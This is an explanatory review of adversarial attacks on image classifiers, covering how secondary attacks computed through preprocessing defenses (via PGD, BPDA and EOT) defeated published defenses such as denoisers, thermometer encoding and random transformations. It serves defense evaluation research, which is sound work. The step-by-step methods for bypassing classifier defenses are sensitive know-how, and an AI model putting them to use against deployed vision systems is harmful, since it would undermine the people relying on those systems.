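# Retraining a defense against attacks computed on the defense itself

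## What a secondary attack is and how it was first observed

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine learning model make a mistake. In the usual example, someone adds a pattern to a photograph that is too faint for a person to notice, and an image classifier then outputs the wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described this effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and produced it for every sample they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every photograph in one altered batch an ostrich.

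A perturbation's pattern matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. Perturbations about a sixteenth as strong, computed for the network under attack, reduced accuracy to zero.

Researchers have since proposed many defenses, and a common design cleans the input before it reaches the classifier. The defender usually trains such a defense on perturbations that fool the undefended classifier. An attacker who knows about the defense can then compute new perturbations against the defense and classifier together. The defender can retrain on those and the attacker can compute another set, and there is no guarantee that the defender will eventually win.

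### Budgets, gradients and universal perturbations

An attacker with no limits could swap the picture for a different one, so researchers set a perturbation budget, which is the largest change allowed, as measured by a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel, the $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean distance, and $\ell_0$ counts how many pixels changed. A common limit for small images is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Since a digital image stores brightness in 256 levels, the attacker can change each pixel by at most eight levels.

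*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) formally defines two common ways to turn this into a score. An evaluator can fix the budget and measure how badly the model does on the worst input within it. Most recent work does this and reports robust accuracy, the accuracy on inputs perturbed by a stated attack within a stated budget. Or the evaluator can leave the budget open and measure how large a perturbation must be, on average, to make the model err. Both numbers are hard to compute exactly for a deep network, and a failed attack proves little because a better one may exist.

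The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget it repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^{t}), y)\right)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct label, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attacker moves each pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi_B$ then clips any pixel outside the budget. Training a network also uses the gradient of the loss, but computes it with respect to the weights and changes them to lower the loss.

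Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the default attack by testing how much its result depends on the random starting point. For individual images, they started the attack from 100,000 random points inside the budget, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients won't find much better perturbations than PGD does. This conjecture applies to models whose gradients are informative. Some defenses hide useful gradients from the attacker without removing the errors, which researchers call gradient masking, and a plain PGD run can fail against these defenses for reasons unrelated to robustness.

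PGD as written is image-specific: the attacker solves a new problem for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern $v$ that fools the model on most inputs it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, look for a $v$ within the budget such that

$$\Pr_{x}\left[f(x+v) \neq f(x)\right] \geq \rho$$

for some chosen target $\rho$. The share of images whose predicted label changes is the fooling ratio, and a defender wants it low. (It counts changed labels, so an image that the model already had wrong can still add to it.) They built one pattern from 10,000 training images, with no pixel moving by more than 10 levels out of 255, and it changed the output of VGG-F, another image classifier, on 93.7% of 50,000 images that had played no part in its construction. Once the pattern exists, attacking a new picture takes one addition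 and no access to the model.

### The defended model as one function

Many defenses leave the classifier alone and put something in front of it. This is a preprocessing defense, and when the step is itself a trained model that removes the perturbation it goes by the name of purifier. Write $P$ for the preprocessing step and $T$ for the classifier. The defended model is the two together:

$$F(x) = T(P(x))$$

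In an oblivious attack, the attacker ignores $P$ and looks for a perturbation $r$ that raises $L(T(x+r), y)$. The defender then runs the result through $F$. In a secondary attack, the attacker instead looks for an $r$ that raises $L(T(P(x+r)), y)$, so the attack is computed on the function the defender has deployed. The budget still applies to $r$, which is added before any cleaning.

The chain rule shows what the oblivious attacker is missing. The gradient of the defended model is

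$$\nabla_x L(F(x), y) = J_P(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(T(z), y)\Big|_{z = P(x)}$$

where the matrix $J_P(x)$ records how each output pixel of $P$ responds to each input pixel. An oblivious attacker leaves $J_P$ out altogether and also takes the classifier's gradient at the wrong place, at $x$ rather than at $P(x)$. If $P$ is an ordinary neural network, standard software supplies the missing factor automatically. If $P$ is random or has no usable derivative, the attacker has to approximate it, either with a smooth stand-in for the gradient (BPDA) or by averaging over many random draws (EOT).

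The term "secondary attacks" comes from Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), who used it in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* for white-box attacks on their own defense. Their defense repairs signals inside the network rather than input pixels, so it doesn't split neatly into $P$ and $T$. The definition still applies because it requires only that the attacker differentiate through everything the defender added. A well-built secondary attack is an adaptive attack, the wider literature's term for an attack designed around how a particular defense works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) advise attackers to include every component of the defense in the attack where possible, especially preprocessing.

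*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) shows how much the change of target matters by testing the same defense against both kinds of attack. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a defense by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues that retrains a classifier with one extra output class for adversarial inputs. The retrained classifier flagged 98.5% of the perturbations computed on the original MNIST classifier as adversarial. When they ran the same attack algorithm on the retrained classifier, the attack succeeded every time. The average $\ell_2$ distance the attacker needed rose from 2.05 to 2.26, or about 10%, a much smaller improvement than the 98.5% detection rate suggests.

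Preprocessing defenses have fared no better. At the CVPR computer vision conference in 2018, Fangzhou Liao and colleagues presented a neural network that removes adversarial noise from an image before a standard classifier labels it. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell to 0% under a budget of 4/255, which is smaller than the budgets in the original paper. They could also make the classifier give every image a wrong label that they had chosen.

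### What the attacker knows

Whether a secondary attack is possible depends on what the attacker can access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, and NIST counts adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also knows the mitigations in place, as white-box. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and observe outputs. A gray-box attacker is in between and might, for instance, know the architecture but not the weights.

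For a defended model $T(P(x))$, a natural gray-box attacker has the classifier $T$ and knows how the defender trained the preprocessing step $P$, but lacks $P$'s weights. In Carlini and Wagner's equivalent case for detectors, the attacker trains a substitute in the same way on separate data and attacks it, expecting the perturbations to work on the original too. They often do. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that perturbations computed for one network cause errors in others with different architectures or training data.

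Authors have used "white-box" in two senses. Liao and colleagues used it for an attacker with full access to the classifier and none to the denoiser, though they acknowledged that "oblivious" was the better word. From here on, this report uses the stricter sense, in which a white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights of everything under attack, including $P$. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, find that researchers have rarely formalized what their attackers know, which makes attacks and threat models hard to compare.

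The assumption that the attacker knows the defense follows Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and reject the idea that a defender can keep the algorithm secret, even in a black-box setting. They do allow small secrets, provided that the defender can easily replace a leaked secret and that an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh randomness at each prediction meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

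Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, built a defense along these lines, with a public algorithm and a secret key. Their attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can observe the classifier's output for any input, but cannot observe the secret block. This threat model is gray-box by design, and they say that they don't address the white-box case. It meets the minimum that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets for any compelling threat model, in which the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can query the model.

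Borkar and colleagues remark that in practice an attacker may have no knowledge of the defense, and they present their secondary attacks as a test "for completeness". This is partly reasonable for universal perturbations, because someone can compute one on a well-known public classifier and print it on a sticker without knowing what defense the camera system uses. But Borkar and colleagues also put their code and models online, as most researchers now do, so if someone deploys their defense, an attacker can download it.

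Another reason is that a model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands anyone who knows less, while the reverse doesn't hold. Athalye and Carlini add from experience that schemes which fail in the white-box setting tend to fail in the black-box one too. They also write that Carlini and Wagner introduced the oblivious case only to show that some defenses couldn't survive even an extremely weak attacker. Oblivious attacks are still worth running as a first check, since failing one is enough to rule out a defense, but passing one is very little evidence that the defense works.

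### The autoencoder that made things worse

The first clear demonstration came within a year of the discovery of adversarial examples by Szegedy and colleagues. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) tested whether preprocessing could remove adversarial perturbations from MNIST digits. They used four classifiers: two small fully connected networks, a classifier built on a 400-unit autoencoder layer (AE400-10), and a convolutional network.

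PGD was not yet in use for this, so they adapted the attack from Szegedy and colleagues. For an image $x$ and a target label $l$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{r} \; c\,\|r\|_2 + L(x+r,\, l)$$

while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the perturbation small and the second pulls the output towards the wrong label, with the constant $c$ setting the balance. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the best $c$ image by image. To save time, Gu and Rigazio chose one $c$ per network, picked so that the total perturbation was as small as possible while more than 99% of the perturbed images still produced errors. There is no fixed budget here. The score is the average distortion the attacker needs, and a higher number is better for the defender.

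Simple cleaning helped only somewhat. A wide Gaussian blur let the convolutional network recover more than half of the adversarial images, but raised its error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. The researchers then trained an autoencoder to clean the images. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, usually through a narrow middle layer. Theirs compressed the 784 pixels of a digit to 128 numbers, then reconstructed the image from them. They trained it to map each adversarial image to its original, and each clean image to itself so that it would leave unperturbed digits alone.

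The autoencoder cut the classifiers' error on adversarial test images from nearly 100% to between 2.2% and 2.7% when it had been trained on perturbations for the same classifier. It also worked on perturbations computed for the other three networks, where the highest error in any pairing was 9.2%. These results are the basis for the headline claim that the autoencoder recovers at least 90% of adversarial errors, whichever network they came from. It raised error on clean digits by a few tenths of a percentage point at most.

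All of those results are for oblivious attacks. Gu and Rigazio then joined each autoencoder to its classifier and ran the attack again on the combined network.

| Classifier | Error on the old perturbations after cleaning | Distortion needed, classifier alone | Distortion needed, autoencoder plus classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10 | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| 200-200-10 | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
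| AE400-10 | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

An informed attacker now needed between 41% and 60% less distortion than with no defense. By contrast, the retrained classifier of Grosse and colleagues had made the attacker's job slightly harder. The convolutional network, the most accurate of the four on clean digits, became the easiest to fool.

Gu and Rigazio define distortion as the mean squared change per pixel, while Szegedy and colleagues use the square root of that quantity. The published values only make sense with the root. Without it, 0.087 would mean a typical change of nearly 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a repeat of the original attack on a 200-200-10 network with a mean distortion of 0.089, so the 0.087 figure looks sound and Gu and Rigazio's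 printed formula is probably a mistake.

The shortcut with $c$ could also explain part of the drop. An attack can only show that some distortion is enough, not that a smaller one would fail, and this attack may have run badly on the plain classifiers. As a rough check, Szegedy and colleagues, who tuned $c$ for each image, needed distortions of 0.058, 0.065 and 0.086 on networks of the same three non-convolutional shapes, though at least two of them had different activation functions. Those values are lower than Gu and Rigazio's for the undefended classifiers, which suggests that the shortcut did weaken the attack, but they are all higher than the values for the stacked networks. The drop is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

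The autoencoder removes old perturbations well but is vulnerable to smaller new ones, and Gu and Rigazio suggest this may be because it learned without any knowledge of the classification objective. It was trained to reproduce pixels, with no penalty for turning a small input change into the output change the classifier is most sensitive to. In terms of the chain rule above, training on old perturbations shapes $P$ around the points where those perturbations lie, but does not prevent $J_P$ from amplifying changes in other directions.

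They saw the same weakness in an autoencoder trained only on Gaussian noise. In that case they blamed imperfect training of the autoencoder, which is a somewhat different explanation, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

They concluded that robust networks have to be trained end to end, with resistance to small input changes built into the objective for the final output. They tried this with a classifier they called a Deep Contractive Network, whose training adds a penalty at each layer for reacting strongly to small changes in that layer's input. The distortion needed for the attack rose to between 0.102 and 0.107, an improvement of 8% to 27% over the plain classifiers, but the attack still produced errors on every image.

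Gu and Rigazio dropped the autoencoder and changed the classifier, so they didn't test whether they could have repaired the stack by training the autoencoder end to end through the classifier, on the perturbations that had just defeated the stack. Two questions remain. How does an attacker compute the second attack, especially when the defense is random or has no usable gradient? And what does a defender gain by retraining on that attack?

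## How to compute an attack through a preprocessing step

Running PGD on a defended model $F(x) = T(P(x))$ is difficult because of $J_P$, the matrix of derivatives of the preprocessing step $P$, which an oblivious attacker leaves out. $J_P$ is zero almost everywhere if $P$ rounds its input, and it changes from run to run if $P$ takes a random crop.

### Preprocessing steps with a usable gradient

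When $P$ is differentiable, the attacker backpropagates through $T$ and then $P$, and uses the resulting gradient in the ordinary PGD update on the uncleaned image. Software computes this gradient in one call, so attacking $F$ takes barely more code than attacking $T$. Athalye and Carlini defeated the denoiser of Liao and colleagues with this method alone.

A differentiable $P$ can still have a useless gradient. Some purifiers run a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. Backpropagating through all these runs is equivalent to backpropagating through one extremely deep network, so the gradient can vanish or explode. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner) describes this as one of three causes of gradient masking, along with operations that have no correct gradient and randomness at prediction time.

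The attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating through a long loop by changing variables. Suppose that $P$ moves every image towards the outputs of a differentiable function $h$, and leaves images of the form $h(z)$ unchanged. The attacker can then search over $z$ instead of pixels and differentiate only $T(h(z))$, which doesn't involve the loop.

### Replacing a missing gradient

JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, and image quilting (rebuilding a picture from patches of clean pictures) all involve discrete choices, so they have no useful derivative. Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, relies on the fact that a preprocessing step has to leave a clean image roughly as it was, or the classifier would stop working. If $P(x) \approx x$, the attacker can treat $J_P$ as the identity matrix:

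$$\nabla_x L(T(P(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(T(z), y)\Big|_{z = P(x)}$$

The attacker cleans the image with the real $P$, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned image. This differs from an oblivious attack only in where the attacker computes the gradient, so every step accounts for what the defense has just removed.

For a $P$ that isn't close to the identity, the attacker picks some other differentiable function $S$ that approximates it and uses its derivative:

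$$\nabla_x L(T(P(x)), y) \approx J_S(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(T(z), y)\Big|_{z = P(x)}$$

Suppose an image has a single pixel of brightness $x$, $P$ rounds $x$ to the nearest quarter, and the classifier's margin is $0.6 - P(x)$, which is positive when the answer is correct. At $x = 0.45$, $P(x)$ is 0.5 and the margin is 0.1. A tiny change in $x$ doesn't change $P(x)$, so the true gradient is zero and plain PGD leaves $x$ where it is. BPDA with the identity treats the slope of $P$ as 1, which gives the margin an estimated slope of $-1$, so the attacker raises $x$. With steps of 0.05, the margin is still 0.1 at $x = 0.50$, 0.55 and 0.60. At $x = 0.65$, $P(x)$ becomes 0.75, the margin falls to $-0.15$, and the classifier is wrong.

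Without rounding, the attacker would have to push $x$ past 0.6, a shift of 0.15. With rounding, $x$ has to reach 0.625, where $P$ switches from 0.5 to 0.75, so the shift is 0.175. The defense stops only attackers whose budget falls between those two shifts, yet someone testing it with plain PGD would find it unbreakable at any budget. Even this small gain depends on the classifier's threshold. If the threshold were 0.7, the attacker would need a shift of 0.25 without rounding but still only 0.175 with it, so rounding would make the attack easier.

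The same example shows why the attacker has to keep the real $P$ in the forward pass. An attacker who used the identity in both directions would see the margin turn negative just past 0.6 and might stop at 0.61, which the real $P$ rounds back down to 0.5. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used a substitute in both directions, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times weaker against another. They also warn that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step follows a slightly inaccurate gradient.

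### Choosing the substitute

Sometimes the attacker can write a good substitute by hand. Thermometer encoding, a defense by Jacob Buckman and colleagues, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. Each entry jumps from 0 to 1, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced the jump with a ramp on the backward pass. They tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. BPDA reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% for the attack that Buckman and colleagues had designed for their own defense.

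Buckman and colleagues had also trained the encoded network on perturbed images and reported 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA reduced that to 30%, well below the 47% accuracy of a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD perturbations without encoding. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attribute the low accuracy to the attack used in training, which was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one. A defender who retrains on badly computed secondary attacks can expect the same problem.

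If the attacker can't find a suitable formula, they can train a small network to imitate $P$, but this can be much worse than assuming the identity. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested it on Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defense by Edward Raff and colleagues that applies a random selection of image transformations in random order. Raff and colleagues had measured its robustness by training a substitute network for each transformation. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it using 40-step PGD with a budget of 16/255, changing only the gradient for the transformations.

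| Gradient used for the transformations | Accuracy left, 26 transformations | Accuracy left, only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained substitutes for most, identity for a few | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for all | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where one exists, substitutes for the rest | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The trained substitutes produced the weakest attacks in both columns. An evaluator who relied on them would report 65% robust accuracy for the differentiable version, but an attack with exact gradients reduces it to 26%, and a stronger attack might reduce it further.

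Sitawarin and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Each output pixel of a substitute network depends only on input pixels within about 11 positions of it, but cropping a 224-pixel-wide image can move content much further. They also trained the substitutes on untouched images, but during the attack most of them receive images that other transformations have already altered. The attack also multiplies the approximations together, so one bad substitute can spoil the whole gradient. They recommend that designers of random-transformation defenses use only differentiable transformations, so that others can test the defense with exact gradients.

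### Averaging over random draws

If $P$ is random, each run has its own gradient, and a step that fools the classifier on one draw may do nothing on the next. Write $P_\theta$ for the preprocessing step with its random choices fixed at $\theta$. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, aims at the average loss over all draws and estimates its gradient from $m$ of them:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[L(T(P_\theta(x)), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(T(P_{\theta_j}(x)), y)$$

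At every PGD step, the attacker makes $m$ fresh draws of the preprocessing step's randomness, averages the gradients over those draws, and uses the sign of the average. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner credit the method to *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017).

The fresh draws matter, as attacks on a defense by Cihang Xie and colleagues show. The defense rescales each image to a random size and then pads it randomly with zeros. Xie and colleagues tried an attack on a small, fixed set of sizes and paddings, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that this attack was weak because the perturbation was fitted to the patterns in the fixed set. With fresh draws and a perturbation budget of 8/255, they reduced accuracy to 0% and could make the classifier output any label they chose. They counted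 an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

Testers have to choose a rule for when an attack counts as a success, because a random defense can give different answers for the same image. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues for judging the defense as the deterministic classifier that results from averaging its outputs over all random draws. A tester approximates this average by running the defense many times. By that standard, the result of a single draw doesn't determine whether an attack succeeded or failed.

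Each extra draw requires another pass through the whole defended model. If a single draw's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $m$ independent draws has variance $\sigma^2/m$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many draws. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that 10 draws per step were enough against a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network. *Stochastic Security* gives 10 to 30 as typical in the literature, and practice has changed little since. *TARO* (2026) proposes a new purifier and tests it with 50 steps and 15 draws per step, or 750 gradient computations for each image.

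An attacker can also spend the same computation on more steps with fewer draws. For a smooth convex problem, Sitawarin and colleagues cite a bound on the error of gradient methods after $k$ steps that is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With $m$ draws per step, $\sigma$ becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ and the noise term becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{km}$. This term therefore depends only on the total number of gradient computations, $km$, however the attacker divides them between steps and draws. The result is at best a guide for neural networks, because attacking one is not a convex problem.

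Lowering the gradient's variance in other ways can matter more than adding draws. EOT computes the loss for each draw and averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues instead average the classifier's raw scores over the draws and use the difference between the highest wrong score and the correct one as the loss. They measured a lower gradient variance with this loss, and reduced it further by giving more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections. They also added momentum, so each step carries over part of the previous ones.

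They tried the new attack on their best random-transformation defense, which they had tuned for robustness and limited to differentiable transformations. On Imagenette, the defense had 89.0% accuracy with no attack. Plain EOT lowered accuracy to 70.8%, which would make the defense look very good, but the new attack lowered it to 6.3%. Adding only momentum lowered accuracy to 23%, and making the other changes without momentum lowered it to 51%. The gap between the attacks was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 33.8% under plain EOT and 29.9% under the new attack, so plain EOT is sometimes nearly good enough. Even the new attack needed more than a thousand steps on Imagenette before accuracy stopped falling, so retraining on it takes a lot of compute.

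### Steps that are both random and non-differentiable

The two methods combine easily. The attacker draws $m$ versions of $P$, runs each one forward as it is, and averages the approximate gradients:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} J_S(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(T(z), y)\Big|_{z = P_{\theta_j}(x)}$$

If the substitute is the identity, this is the classifier's gradient averaged over $m$ differently cleaned copies of the image. If the substitute depends on the random choices, as it would for a rotation or a crop, the attacker uses a matching $S_{\theta_j}$ for each draw. When a defense chains several steps, the attacker can use exact gradients for some and approximations for the rest, as in the last row of the BaRT table.

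Pixel deflection, by Aaditya Prakash and colleagues, is random and non-differentiable. It replaces some randomly chosen pixels with their neighbors and then denoises the result. Athalye and Carlini attacked it and the denoiser of Liao and colleagues, both from CVPR 2018, under the same budget of 4/255 on ImageNet. They used BPDA for pixel deflection's replacement operation, and accuracy fell to 0%. They could also make the model assign a label of their choosing to 97% of images, counting an image only if it received that label in nine out of ten runs.

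*DRIFT* (2025) repeats these results on newer classifiers, including two vision transformers. It reports that JPEG compression and BaRT both fall to nearly zero accuracy under BPDA with EOT. It also reports 60.19% accuracy for its own filter-based defense on one network, but this figure depends on how well the same kind of attack works against the filters.

A defense may go untested because attacking it takes too much memory or computation. *DRIFT* has no result for a diffusion purifier because the full gradients needed too much memory. This kind of purifier removes perturbations by adding noise and then using a generative model to remove the noise. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) attacks purifiers for sound recordings with identity BPDA and EOT, but leaves out a rival purifier that needs three diffusion passes for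 every evaluation.

### The ICLR 2018 defenses

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed BPDA for a review of defenses at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. They attacked all nine accepted defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, each under the conditions stated in its paper. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

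| Defense | What defeated it | Data and budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | BPDA | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0% |
| Input transformations | BPDA, EOT or both | ImageNet, $\ell_2$ budget | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | EOT | ImageNet, 8/255 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | EOT | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | High-confidence oblivious attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% |
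| PixelDefend | BPDA | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | BPDA, partly | MNIST, $\ell_2$ budget | 55% |

The other two defenses train the classifier itself on perturbed images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found no gradient masking in either and couldn't disprove their designers' claims. One is the method of Mądry and colleagues, and the designers of the other claimed much less robustness.

Chuan Guo and colleagues tested five input transformations, which alter an image before classification. The strongest kept more than 60% accuracy in their tests, and they credited much of this to the attacker not knowing the random choices. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked random cropping and rescaling with EOT, and used BPDA with the identity for JPEG compression and for reducing the number of brightness levels. They needed both methods for the two most elaborate transformations, which were image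 quilting and a method that drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly. Accuracy with the strongest of the five fell to 0%, and the classifier gave every image the label the attackers had chosen.

They describe the budget for that attack as the smallest that Guo and colleagues considered, but report it as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in the results table. The larger figure is about 13 brightness levels out of 255 and the smaller is about one, so it is hard to say how faint the perturbations were.

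PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are early purifiers that use a generative model, which is trained to produce realistic images. PixelDefend looks for a more probable image close to the input. Its designers reported 46% accuracy and thought an attack through the whole process was impractical because the gradients vanish and the computation is so long. An attack with BPDA avoids both problems on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 9%.

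Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest image its generator can produce. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found misclassified digits that the generator can produce, so a perfect version of the defense would leave them unchanged and have 0% accuracy. The real version searches for the closest image imperfectly and often changes such digits enough that they no longer fool the classifier. The researchers' BPDA attack on the real version succeeded only 45% of the time. The other 55% of attempts seem to have failed more because the search is unreliable than because the idea behind the defense works, and a better attack could succeed more often.

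### Whether randomness removes errors

A random preprocessing step makes the attacker's gradient noisy. This slows the attack, but the defended model doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue that most of the apparent benefit comes from slowing the attack, and that the slowdown is smaller than people had assumed.

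They repeated published attacks on five defenses with EOT switched off, so each attack used one random draw per step. In most cases they also made the steps smaller or more numerous. One of the five defenses isn't random, but earlier attackers had averaged over random noise to get a usable gradient. Success rates stayed between 96.1% and 100%, and against random resizing and padding, 200 gradient computations did as well as the original 30,000. With small steps, PGD uses many different draws along the way and so averages over them without any special technique.

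Averaging over several noise draws at each step begins to help the attack when the noise is strong. Gao and colleagues attacked classifiers that add Gaussian noise to each ImageNet picture, aiming for a chosen label. At the higher of two noise levels, 100 steps with 10 draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, while 1,000 steps with one draw each succeeded on 34.8%, though both attacks used 1,000 draws in total. So trading steps for draws is not always an even exchange, although the convex bound would suggest it is.

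A defender might respond by adding more randomness, but the classifier then has to work on the more heavily randomized images. Defenders usually fine-tune the classifier on randomly transformed images until it gives the same answer for every random draw. Gao and colleagues point out that if the transformation no longer affects the classifier's output at all, the classifier and its gradient behave as if the defense weren't there.

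Gao and colleagues work this out in a case with one number per input. The number $x$ comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, centered on $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, and the undefended classifier outputs the sign of $x$. The defense adds a random shift with mean 1 and variance 1 to $x$. The attacker can move $x$ by up to 1 in either direction. They define robust accuracy as the share of initially correct answers that stay correct under attack. The last column shows robust accuracy multiplied by clean accuracy, which is the share of all inputs still classified correctly after the attack.

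| Version | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive | All inputs still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Classifier adjusted to the shift | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Adjusted, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

(In one place, the paper's appendix gives 67.7% for the second row's survival rate, but its formula yields 70.4%.) The last column shows that the random shift does not improve robustness at this budget. The survival rate rises by 11 percentage points only because the shift makes the classifier wrong on more clean inputs, which the rate excludes. Adjusting the classifier and taking a vote eliminate that increase.

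Experiments on images show a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues attacked classifiers on Imagenette behind up to six of BaRT's transformations. Fine-tuning brought clean accuracy above 90%, and the same attack, far less effective before, then succeeded almost every time. Their CIFAR-10 results with Gaussian noise are less clear. At a noise level of 0.25, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 14.7% to 77.9% and the success of a targeted attack from 1.1% to 29.5%. Before fine-tuning, the model was barely better than guessing among ten classes, so its resistance means little, but the fine-tuned model still resisted most attempts. Even allowing for targeted attacks being harder than untargeted ones, this is weaker evidence against noise than the BaRT result is against image transformations.

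Randomness helps against black-box attackers. In a plain-language summary, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), Gao and colleagues accept that it hinders an attacker with few queries, but they know of no evidence that random preprocessing works against a white-box attacker. Black-box attackers can also average over the randomness. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that a query-only attack that repeats each query several times and averages the outputs succeeded roughly 70% to 80% of the time against three earlier randomized defenses.

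Defenders of randomization can fairly reply that some random defenses come with a proof. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote, and the margin of the vote can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size would change the result. Gao and colleagues exempt it from their criticism for this reason. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) also inject noise to obtain a guarantee in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*. On CIFAR-10 they report over 82% clean accuracy and a guaranteed 45% accuracy against any perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 0.5. A cleverer secondary attack can lower any empirical figure in this section but not a valid guarantee.

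Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat attack and defense as a game and prove that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier can outperform it. They report 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for their randomized classifier under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for a classifier trained on perturbed images. The theorem doesn't guarantee that adding noise or random crops to an existing classifier will produce such a classifier, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their own attacks that randomness rarely helps without a principled reason for using it.

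The case with one number per input is also too simple to show whether a vote over noisy copies can improve a classifier. It has a single boundary between the classes, and averaging over symmetric noise leaves that boundary where it was, so the vote restores the original classifier exactly. An image classifier's boundary curves through thousands of dimensions. Averaging can smooth out some of the bends where adversarial perturbations lie, so the vote can be a better classifier than the original. Sitawarin and colleagues mention this smoothing as an explanation for the success of random defenses.

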